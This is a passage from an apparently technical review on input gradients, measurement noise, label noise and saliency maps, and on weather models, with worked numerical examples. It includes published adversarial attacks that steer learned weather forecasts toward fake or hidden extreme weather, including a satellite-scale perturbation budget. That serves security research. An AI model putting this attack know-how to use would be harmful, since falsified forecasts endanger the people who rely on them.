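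When inputs are correlated, noise in one can shift part of its fitted weight to another. Suppose a house's price depends only on its floor area, with a coefficient of 2, and the number of rooms has a correlation of 0.8 with the true area. The true area and the number of rooms both have variance 1. If the recorded area also contains noise with variance 1 but the number of rooms is exact, the fitted weights are 0.53 for area and 1.18 for rooms, so the number of rooms has the larger gradient even though it has no effect of its own on the price.

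Shrinkage can also send a correction in the wrong direction. Suppose y = 2z, where z is the true value of a single input. If z has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, the model learns a weight of 0.4. For a record with a true value of 1 and a recorded value of 3, the target is 2 but the model outputs 1.2. Removing the loss means raising the input to 5, when it should fall to 1. Across all records, this correction makes each input five times its true value, and the average squared error in the inputs rises from 4 to 16.

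DenoGrad can have this problem because it trains its network on noisy records before correcting them. Correcting the target as well would reduce the error. Fitting the weights and corrections together can avoid the problem. For a linear model with a known ratio of input noise to target noise, this approach recovers the true coefficient as the dataset grows.

### How input noise affects the output

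The first-order expansion also shows how uncertain a prediction is when its inputs are noisy. If the input errors have covariance matrix S, they add about

gᵀSg = Σᵢⱼ gᵢgⱼSᵢⱼ

to the variance of the output. Statisticians call this calculation the delta method.

Suppose the input errors in the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. They add 0.04 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.05 to the output variance. The third input ranks last in a saliency map but accounts for 95% of this variance.

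The signs of the gradient also matter when errors are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same error, the two effects partly cancel, and the error adds (2 − 1)² × 0.01 = 0.01 to the variance instead of 0.05. A map of absolute values does not show this cancellation.

The delta method can fail where the gradient changes quickly. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), the slope at x = 1 is 0.034. If the noise in x has a standard deviation of 0.2, the method predicts an output standard deviation of 0.007. The true value is 0.015, because errors that lower x reach the steeper part of the curve.

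Martin and Elster avoid the linear approximation by sampling possible true inputs and measuring how much the predictions vary. As they increased the assumed input noise, the share of uncertainty attributed to target noise fell. For a linear model with normally distributed data, different splits between input noise and target noise can fit the data equally well.

### Random errors in the targets

Random errors in the targets don't necessarily bias the output gradient. Bishop explains that a model fitted to a large dataset learns the average target for each input, so independent errors cancel. The errors still affect each record's loss gradient, which can't be used on its own to tell a wrong target from a wrong input.

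The cancellation fails when a flexible model fits every noisy target separately. Suppose two houses have scaled floor areas of 1.0 and 1.1, and their target errors differ by 1. Fitting both errors adds about 10 to the average slope between the two houses. The loss gradient is zero at both records because the model fits them perfectly, but the output gradient is large between them.

### Wrong labels and adversarial vulnerability

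In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove that fitting wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even when its test accuracy is high. Their theorem assumes that a limited number of small balls contain much of the data, with a reasonable share in each ball and only one true class per ball. If labels are wrong at random and the training set is large enough, every ball will probably contain a mislabelled example. A classifier that fits all the training labels misclassifies that example, so an attacker can make it misclassify any other input in the ball by moving the input to the same point.

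The required budget is twice the ball's radius. If 100 balls split all the data equally and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough for a 95% guarantee.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions about the balls. They prove that, for any data in a bounded region, at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable once the training set is large enough. The required size can be impractical, about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for handwritten digits with a max-norm budget of 0.2, but experiments show the effect with 50,000.

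Paleka and Sanyal also prove that no general theorem can do much better. In high dimensions, some classifier can fit an exponentially large set of noisy labels and stay robust almost everywhere by changing its answer only very close to the mislabelled points. They suggest that noisy labels reduce robustness more in neural networks because each wrong label affects a wider region around its point, especially off the data manifold. The experiments fit this explanation, but they only conjecture a general result for simple networks.

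Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a small artificial problem. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. With enough noise in the images, the network could memorise the wrong labels. For some proportions of wrong labels, its test error stayed near zero while its error under a 400-step PGD attack rose sharply. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal features. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training, and stopping early left fewer adversarial examples. On the full digit dataset, wrong labels also raised the error under attack much faster than they raised the ordinary test error.

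Labelling mistakes made by people seem to harm robustness less than random ones do. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabelled about 9% and 40% of the images, respectively. Both networks were more robust than networks trained with the same proportions of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. People mislabelled unusual images more often, and such images have fewer correctly labelled neighbours for an attacker to exploit.

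Methods that look for large losses also miss wrong labels that the network has fitted, because the mislabelled images have almost no loss. The harm is to correctly labelled images nearby. Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the digit labels, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But about 9,000 of the 60,000 labels had been randomised, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

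Adversarially trained networks also misclassify some rare but correctly labelled images. Sanyal and colleagues paired such training images with similar test images that the network also misclassified, although an ordinary network classified both correctly. A training image with a high loss may therefore contain a mistake, or it may be one of the few examples that teach the model about an unusual case.

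### Bias shared by the whole dataset

A model can learn a consistent bias as if it were part of the true pattern, as with the sensor that always read 2 units too high. If the bias differs between classes, the model can use it to predict the label.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images whose apparent skill came mostly from recognising file formats. The researchers collected 169,751 WebP photographs from product reviews and generated 16,776 synthetic images in JPEG. On new products, the detector scored 0.9999, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.09. When the researchers converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

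The researchers first tried to remove the bias by converting the synthetic training images to WebP and training a new detector, but the detector learned to recognise the conversion. It scored 0.9976 on converted images, while for synthetic images in their original format, its median estimated probability that an image was synthetic was only 0.0004. Applying the same final conversion to both classes raised the score on original files by 0.176 on average. Some traces of earlier processing remained, and a third of the images still crossed the decision threshold under at least one of eight compression histories.

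A correction based on the loss gradient could not have repaired the original data. The loss was close to zero, so few records would have looked wrong. Changing the inputs to reduce the remaining loss would tend to strengthen whatever traces the detector already used. A saliency map could accurately mark those traces without showing that they came from the file format. A new test set with the same bias would not expose the problem either.

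An error shared by the inputs and targets can also increase a coefficient. *Noise & pattern* (2025) adds the same random noise to a network's input and its target image, and shows that the resulting penalty pulls the output gradient toward the gradient of a network that copies its input. Forecasts can have this problem when the same faulty instrument measures both the current value and the value to be predicted.

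### Saliency maps on real data

Kuturin and colleagues also tested saliency maps for their detectors. One measure, infidelity, is the mismatch between the score change predicted from a map and the actual change when parts of the image are blurred, so lower is better. On 184 images, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 3.31, and two versions of Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to internal features instead of pixels, had 2.14 and 1.22. Constant control maps, which contain no information about the image, did better, at about 1.1 to 1.2.

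The gradient methods were also unstable. After the researchers added slight noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to between −0.09 and 0.09 in the worst cases, so the pixels' importance had been reordered almost at random. Some of this change may reflect a real change in which pixels the detector relied on, because a detector of synthetic images can depend on faint patterns that noise disturbs.

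Kuturin and colleagues got a more favourable result from a different test, in which they blurred the most important regions first and measured how fast the score fell. For their final detector, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both beat a random map, on 200 locally edited photographs and on 60 fully synthetic images. This is consistent with the infidelity result, because a map can rank regions usefully without predicting how much the score will change. The result also depended on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map for it beat the random one on those images.

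The method of removing image regions can affect the result too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower value means a more faithful map. These are some of the results:

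| Map | Patches replaced with black | Patches replaced with white | Patches excluded from the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the three methods are almost indistinguishable from the random map. The black and white values lay outside the range of real scans, so the test partly measured how the model reacts to unrealistic inputs. The test in the last column avoids this problem by preventing the transformer from using the removed patches, and all three methods clearly beat the random map. These methods use gradients inside the network, so the results do not apply directly to pixel gradients.

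Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored well, at 0.336, although their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking might change with a more accurate one.

Brain imaging allows a more direct test when researchers can separately estimate what a saliency map should show. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify a person's task from brain activity. They compared the networks' saliency maps with reference maps estimated for each person, and their adversarial training method produced the closest match.

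### Competing readings of a large loss gradient

The loss gradient combines the error with the model's sensitivity, so a large entry is ambiguous. Zimmermann and Neuneier partly recognised this in 1997. They averaged the size of each input's loss gradient over the training records. They wrote that a small average may mean that the input is unimportant or that the network fits it perfectly, while a large one indicates an important input that the network fits imperfectly. They recommended adding more training noise to inputs with large averages to make the model smoother.

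In a linear model, this average is the mean absolute error times the size of the input's weight. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as a saliency map does and cannot be used to identify a badly measured one. Measurement noise can even lower an input's rank by shrinking its weight.

A large loss gradient on a single record has at least five possible readings, and more than one may be true:

| Reading | What it means | Evidence in its favour |
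|---|---|---|
| Influential feature | The input has a real effect on the target | Changing that quantity in the world changes the outcome |
| Poor fit | The model has learned the relationship incorrectly | Similar records have errors in the same direction |
| Vulnerable direction | The model is sensitive to a change that should not matter | The sensitivity differs between equally accurate models |
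| Recording error | The recorded input or target is wrong | A new measurement gives a different value |
| Rare valid case | The record is correct but unlike the others | A new measurement confirms it |

Repeated measurements help most with random input noise. If two readings of the same quantity have independent errors, the average squared difference between them is twice the noise variance. In the earlier example, this average would be 8, which gives a noise variance of 4. The readings have a variance of 5, so the true values have a variance of 1. The fitted weight of 0.4 is therefore one fifth of the true coefficient, and multiplying it by 5 gives the correct value of 2. But a fault that adds the same amount to both readings cancels out of the difference, so detecting it requires another instrument or a known reference.

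Known noise levels show whether an error is surprising. For the faulty record (1, 1, 2), the running example outputs 2 instead of the target of 1. If every input and the target have a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the delta method gives the error a standard deviation of 0.25. An error of 1 is then four standard deviations from zero and worth investigating. If x₃ instead has a standard deviation of 2, the error's standard deviation is 1.03, so an error of 1 is unsurprising. The covariance-weighted correction then lowers x₃ by 1.89, almost to its true value of 0.

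Comparing independently trained models helps separate properties of the data from accidents of training. Networks that start from different random weights should differ in the arbitrary parts of their gradients, which point off the data manifold. Training two networks on separate halves of the data can also reveal memorised labels, since neither network has fitted the wrong labels in the other half. Recording errors and rare valid cases may both still have large losses, so someone has to check the original source or take a new measurement to tell them apart.

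Models that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. Two detectors trained on the original WebP and JPEG files would probably both learn to recognise the formats, so Kuturin and colleagues also tested five public detectors that they had not trained on their data. Converting the synthetic images changed those detectors' scores by at most 0.07. The public detectors were weak on these images, but the small changes in their scores suggest that the conversion had not simply destroyed the evidence of synthesis. A second model can also help test corrections, as in the weather forecasts discussed next, if it does not share the first model's errors.

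## Weather forecasting: sensitivity, attack and correction in one system

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis or initial condition. This estimate contains errors because instruments are imperfect and leave gaps, and the forecast model adds errors of its own. Researchers have used the input gradients of weather models to find out what a forecast depends on, to produce false forecasts and to correct the starting state. Several separately built weather models can also start from the same state, which allows a test that is rarely possible in other fields.

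### Estimating the starting state

In data assimilation, forecasting centres combine new observations with a short forecast made from their previous estimate of the atmosphere's state. Suppose the short forecast gives a temperature of 10 °C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with an error variance of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is 11 °C, which is closer to the forecast because the forecast has the smaller variance. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the observations (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*).

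Variational data assimilation does the same for the whole atmosphere by minimising one objective. In its four-dimensional form, 4D-Var, the observations come from different times within a window of several hours:

J(x) = ½(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + ½ Σₜ (yₜ − H(Mₜ(x)))ᵀR⁻¹(yₜ − H(Mₜ(x))).

Here x is the starting state, x_b is the short forecast (the background), and yₜ are the observations at time t. Mₜ runs the weather model from x to time t, and H converts the result into quantities that instruments measure. B and R are the covariance matrices of the background and observation errors. This is an errors-in-variables objective with the background in place of the recorded input. The usual form treats the weather model as perfect, so it attributes every misfit to errors in the starting state or the observations.

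Minimising J requires its gradient with respect to x. For a physics-based model, programmers write an adjoint, a second program that carries derivatives backwards through a linearised version of the model. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, recommends it as more efficient than changing the inputs and rerunning the model. In a neural network, backpropagation computes the gradient. Higgs (2026) notes that saliency maps based on plain gradients are closely related to adjoint sensitivities.

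Learned weather models need no separate adjoint. GraphCast, for example, takes two atmospheric states six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and a backward pass through all of them gives the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the two starting states. In the version with a one-degree grid, this gradient has about 10.8 million entries. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses data assimilation to reconstruct past weather.

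### Sensitivity maps of cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, tested whether such gradients make physical sense. They studied Xynthia, a 2010 storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe. They used a learned model called SFNO to compute the gradient of the wind's average kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. They then compared the resulting maps with those that other researchers had made using the adjoint of a physics-based model.

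The maps were very similar. Both highlighted a narrow band of moist air stretching from west of the Azores toward Portugal, and both showed that a sharper contrast in moisture across this band would strengthen the wind. Lengthening the forecast from 24 to 48 hours moved the sensitive regions west, as expected, because weather in this region generally travels east.

Baño-Medina and colleagues also checked the gradient by changing the starting state and rerunning the forecast. The variables have different units, which would distort a plain gradient step, so they multiplied each entry by the square of how much that variable had changed during the forecast. They then scaled the result to the size of typical analysis errors, at most about 1 °C for temperature and 1 metre per second for wind. Adding this change raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in places, and subtracting it lowered the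 energy by about as much. The near symmetry suggests that the first-order expansion works reasonably well over 36 hours. When they shifted the same change 20 degrees west, the forecast hardly changed.

Two results suggested unphysical behaviour. The map showed some sensitivity high in the atmosphere, for which the researchers knew of no physical explanation. SFNO also depended very strongly on geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure level. Geopotential is closely related to other inputs, so the network may have used it in their place, just as a house-price model can rely on the number of rooms when floor area is badly measured.

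The comparison was qualitative because the two models used different starting data, variables and grids. It covered only one storm in detail. Like other saliency maps, these maps show where an error in the starting state would affect the forecast, but they don't show where the starting state was actually wrong.

### Steering a forecast toward false weather

An attacker can use the gradient to make the forecast match weather that will not happen. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, another learned model, by minimising

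‖f(x + d) − t‖²,

where f is the 24-hour forecast and t is the false target, here the weather for 120 hours after the start. Like other attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, this one lowers a loss. With no limit on the changes, the forecast came closer to the false target than to the true weather. Changing only the temperature near the ground worked almost as well. Confining the changes to a region around South America altered the forecast there but didn't reproduce the target, perhaps because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions.

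Arif and colleagues compared the size of these changes with random noise that barely affects FourCastNet's forecasts. The temperature attack had 0.565 times the Euclidean length of the noise, and the regional attack 0.105 times. However, the noise covered all 20 variables across the globe, while each attack changed only one. Among the values each attack changed, the typical change was about 2.5 times as large as the noise for the temperature attack and twice as large for the regional attack. The result shows that the direction of a change matters, but it doesn't show that these changes would be hard to notice.

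Imgrund and colleagues used much smaller changes against GenCast, a diffusion model from Google. GenCast produces each 12-hour forecast by removing noise in 40 steps, and backpropagating through all of them takes too much computation, so the researchers approximated each forecast with two steps, one at high noise and one at low noise. They drew new noise levels for each of the attack's 50 iterations.

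The changes to each variable had to average zero and have a standard deviation no more than 0.25% of the background error's. This limit was meant to be smaller than what an attacker could achieve by controlling one of the roughly 100 satellites that contribute data. The standard deviation is calculated over the whole globe, so local changes can be larger. For example, if an attacker altered only 100 of the 65,160 grid points, each change could be about 25 times the limit.

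The attack targeted 100 cities at random times in 2022, two days ahead. The following table gives the average results:

| Forecast | Noise needed to predict extreme weather | Increase at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | Less than 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The last column assumes a defender who knows the normal amount of noise exactly and tests whether the total has increased. A real defender would have to estimate the normal amount.

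Imgrund and colleagues could also hide real disasters from the forecast. They removed the rain predicted for the target region during Cyclone Amphan in 2020, starting two and a half days before the cyclone's peak. In the altered forecast, the storm released its rain over the sea and weakened before landfall, which could look plausible to a forecaster. They also moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. When they hid the 2006 European heat wave, the altered forecast was too cold, with temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

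A real attacker would face further obstacles. The experiments changed the finished analysis, but someone who controls a satellite can change only its observations, which assimilation then combines with other data. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replace old ones. The attack also requires the model's weights, though these are public for many leading weather models.

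The real atmosphere also amplifies small differences, so a model's large response to a small change isn't necessarily a fault. Running the altered state in a physics-based model would help show whether the response is physical. Imgrund and colleagues considered this as a defence but found two problems. If forecasters checked only predictions of extreme weather, they would miss an attack that hid a storm. And a disagreement between the two models wouldn't prove an attack, since GenCast sometimes predicts extreme events better than physics-based models do.

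### Correcting the starting state in hindsight

If the target is the weather that actually occurred, the same optimisation becomes a correction. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, applied it to GraphCast as follows:

1. Start from the ERA5 state and run a two-day forecast.
2. Measure the weighted squared difference between the forecast and ERA5 at every six-hour step.
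3. Move both input states against the gradient of this loss, and repeat for a set number of iterations.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the corrected state.

They lengthened the forecast gradually because the gradient becomes harder to follow beyond about five days. For 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, the correction lowered the ten-day error by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%. However, the method can't improve forecasts of future weather, because it needs to know that weather in advance.

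Vonich and Hakim then gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. Its average improvement peaked at 21% on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some forecasts became worse. They conclude that the changes correct both errors in the analysis and errors specific to GraphCast. An earlier study of a single heat wave had suggested that GraphCast's own errors played little part, because the two models improved by similar amounts, but the larger sample contradicted this.

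The 21% may understate how much the data improved. Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two corrected input times and doesn't use vertical wind or rainfall. Its finer grid also required interpolation, which adds errors.

Vonich and Hakim give three arguments that their corrections are not a kind of adversarial attack: attacks raise the loss whereas their method lowers it, every starting time reached a similarly low error, and one starting state had to reproduce 56 successive weather states. The first argument is weak, because the attack by Arif and colleagues also lowered a loss. The third is stronger, because a long sequence of real weather is much harder to match than a single false event.

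The average correction was also physically plausible. It strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average correction to every starting state lowered the loss by only 1–2%. Most of the improvement came from changes specific to each date, and the pattern in the average correction provides little evidence about those changes.

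### Better forecasts from worse starting states

ECMWF researchers had encountered the same problem two decades earlier. In *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations*, Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004) studied corrections that forecasters called "key analysis errors". They ran a physics-based model for two days, compared the result with the later analysis, and used the adjoint to adjust the starting state in a few steps. In one case, the method corrected temperature errors of up to 12 °C east of Japan by changing temperatures over Japan two days earlier by 1.2 °C.

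They repeated the calculation with three norms. The first measured the energy of the change. The second used the background-error covariance B, so its correction multiplies the gradient by B, just as the covariance-weighted correction multiplied it by C. The third also took account of where observations had already reduced the uncertainty. All three improved forecasts for days 2 to 7 by similar amounts, but the energy norm gave small-scale, wave-like corrections, while the other two gave smooth, broad ones. In places over eastern Japan, the energy norm's correction had the opposite sign to the other two.

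At most one of these corrections could be right in detail, so the researchers compared the forecasts with independent observations from aircraft, weather stations, satellites and other instruments. If a corrected state is closer to the truth, its forecast should fit the observations better from the beginning. But over two months of daily forecasts, the corrected forecasts fitted worse for about the first 12 hours and better only after that. The differences were small, but most were statistically significant because there were around 100,000 observations for each hour. In the published version of the paper, Isaksen, Fisher and colleagues (2005) add that the early fit got even worse with more iterations.

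The corrections had therefore made the starting state less accurate in a way that happened to improve the later forecast. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that the norms may have described the analysis errors poorly, or that the problem may have been the assumption that the model is linear and free of error. They point out that 4D-Var makes the same assumptions, but that these matter less over its shorter window of 6 or 12 hours. The background term in 4D-Var also penalises changes that are unlikely given the short forecast.

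### Changing the model instead of the data

As in Clearning, changing either the data or the model can remove the misfit in a forecast of a single number. Suppose the true state is 1.25 and grows by a factor of 2.4, so the later observation is 3. The recorded state is 1 and the model's growth factor is 2, which gives a forecast of 2. Raising either the state to 1.5 or the factor to 3 would remove the error, as would any other state and factor whose product is 3.

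In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tested this with GraphCast on 36 starting dates in 2017. They changed the weights by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-1 change to it needs only 2,000 adjustable numbers.

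Correcting the weights worked almost as well as correcting the starting state. Over the ten days, correcting only the starting state lowered GraphCast's loss by 79%, compared with 76% for only the weights and 80% for both. Even a change with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, applied to one weight matrix, lowered the error on day 10 by 71%. But each starting date had its own weight change, fitted to the weather that followed, so these results are not evidence of a generally better model.

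The researchers then penalised the two kinds of change by different amounts to shift the correction from one to the other. The following figures are average reductions in the error of the 500-hectopascal height, a standard measure of weather patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, over days 1 to 10:

| Penalty favours | GraphCast, both changes | GraphCast, data change only | Pangu-Weather, data change only |
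|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 74% | About 0% | 0% |
| Neither | About 80% | 29% | 8% |
| Changing the data | 77% | 75% | 13% |

GraphCast's total improvement hardly depended on how the correction was divided between the data and the weights, so it did not show which division was right. Vonich and Hakim had expected Pangu-Weather to do best at an intermediate setting, where changes to the weights could correct GraphCast's own errors. Instead, Pangu-Weather's ten-day average kept rising as the data changes grew, although far more slowly than GraphCast's. An intermediate setting was best only on the first two days.

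A similar ambiguity affects weak-constraint 4D-Var, which estimates errors in the model along with the starting state. Forecasting centres separate model errors from errors in the starting state by assuming that they differ in properties such as spatial scale or duration. This works only if the assumptions match the real errors.

### Requiring a second model to agree

Researchers have long compared models by starting one from another's analysis. Vonich and Hakim built such a comparison into the correction itself. At each iteration, they computed a change to the data and a change to the weights, then tested the data change in both models:

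- If both forecasts improved, they kept the data change.
- If only GraphCast's improved, they rejected the data change and kept the weight change.
- If only Pangu-Weather's improved, they kept neither.
- If the loss did not fall, they made no change.

The one-number forecast shows what this rule, called gating, can achieve. Suppose that a second model also starts from the recorded state of 1. Small increases in the state help the second model until its own forecast reaches 3, and then the weights of the first model have to remove the remaining error. The result depends on the second model's growth factor:

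| Second model's factor | Corrected state | First model's new factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, the true value | 1.25 | 2.4 | Both corrections are right |
| 2, the first model's error | 1.5 | 2 | The model error passes into the data |
| 3, an error in the other direction | 1 | 3 | The data error passes into the weights |

In each case, the first model ends up with the second model's factor. The method separates the errors correctly only if the second model is right.

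For the real models, gating had these effects on the same ten-day measure:

| Forecast | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, data change only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, data change only | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, data and weight changes | Not applicable | 75% |

The gap between the models fell from about 64 percentage points to 10. GraphCast still improved by 75% with both changes, so the weight change provided most of the improvement that the data change no longer did. This suggests that much of the original data correction had compensated for GraphCast's errors. Some of the remaining gap may exist because Pangu-Weather's forecasts were already more accurate and had less room to improve.

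However, the weight change can't be treated as a separate estimate of GraphCast's errors. Without the data change, it improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. The two changes became dependent on each other during the optimisation, and the weights may have overfitted to one weather sequence.

The rise from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the gate used the same measure on the same ten days to decide which data changes to accept. A third model would have provided a more independent test. Part of gating's benefit came from stopping in time, since continued optimisation for GraphCast without it eventually made Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. The ungated correction, taken at its best point for Pangu-Weather, beat the gated one on half of the dates. Gating's more consistent benefit was to bring the two models' improvements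 closer together, which it did on all 36 dates.

### Shared errors and overfitting

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that agreement between models doesn't prove that the starting state is more accurate. An error shared by GraphCast and Pangu-Weather can pass the gate, as in the second row of the one-number example. Shared errors are plausible because both models were trained on ERA5. An attack can also transfer from one model to another, so success in a second model doesn't rule out an adversarial change.

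ERA5 also supplied both the starting states and the weather used to judge the forecasts. If it has a consistent bias, a correction that reproduces the bias will appear to succeed. In their earlier study, Vonich and Hakim repeated 12 corrections with another reanalysis, MERRA-2, and found similar improvements. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a peculiarity of ERA5, but each test still judged forecasts against the reanalysis that supplied their starting states. Vonich and Hakim say that establishing greater accuracy would require independent observations and more forecast models. Isaksen and colleagues' comparison of the first hours of the forecast with observations is one way to do this.

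In the final experiment of the November study, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate weight change for each day of the forecast and lowered the loss by 87%, more than any fixed correction had. They think so much flexibility makes overfitting more likely, but they couldn't determine where real correction ends and overfitting begins, even for the simpler methods.

This affects Vonich and Hakim's earlier claim about the limits of prediction. Scientists have generally put the limit for forecasts of particular weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim had corrected the starting state over 32 days for 61 dates and produced forecasts with some skill for up to 33 days. They argued that the atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long on large scales. They now call that interpretation uncertain, even though those forecasts left GraphCast's weights unchanged. A starting state with millions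 of adjustable values might have reproduced the later weather partly by compensating for GraphCast's errors.
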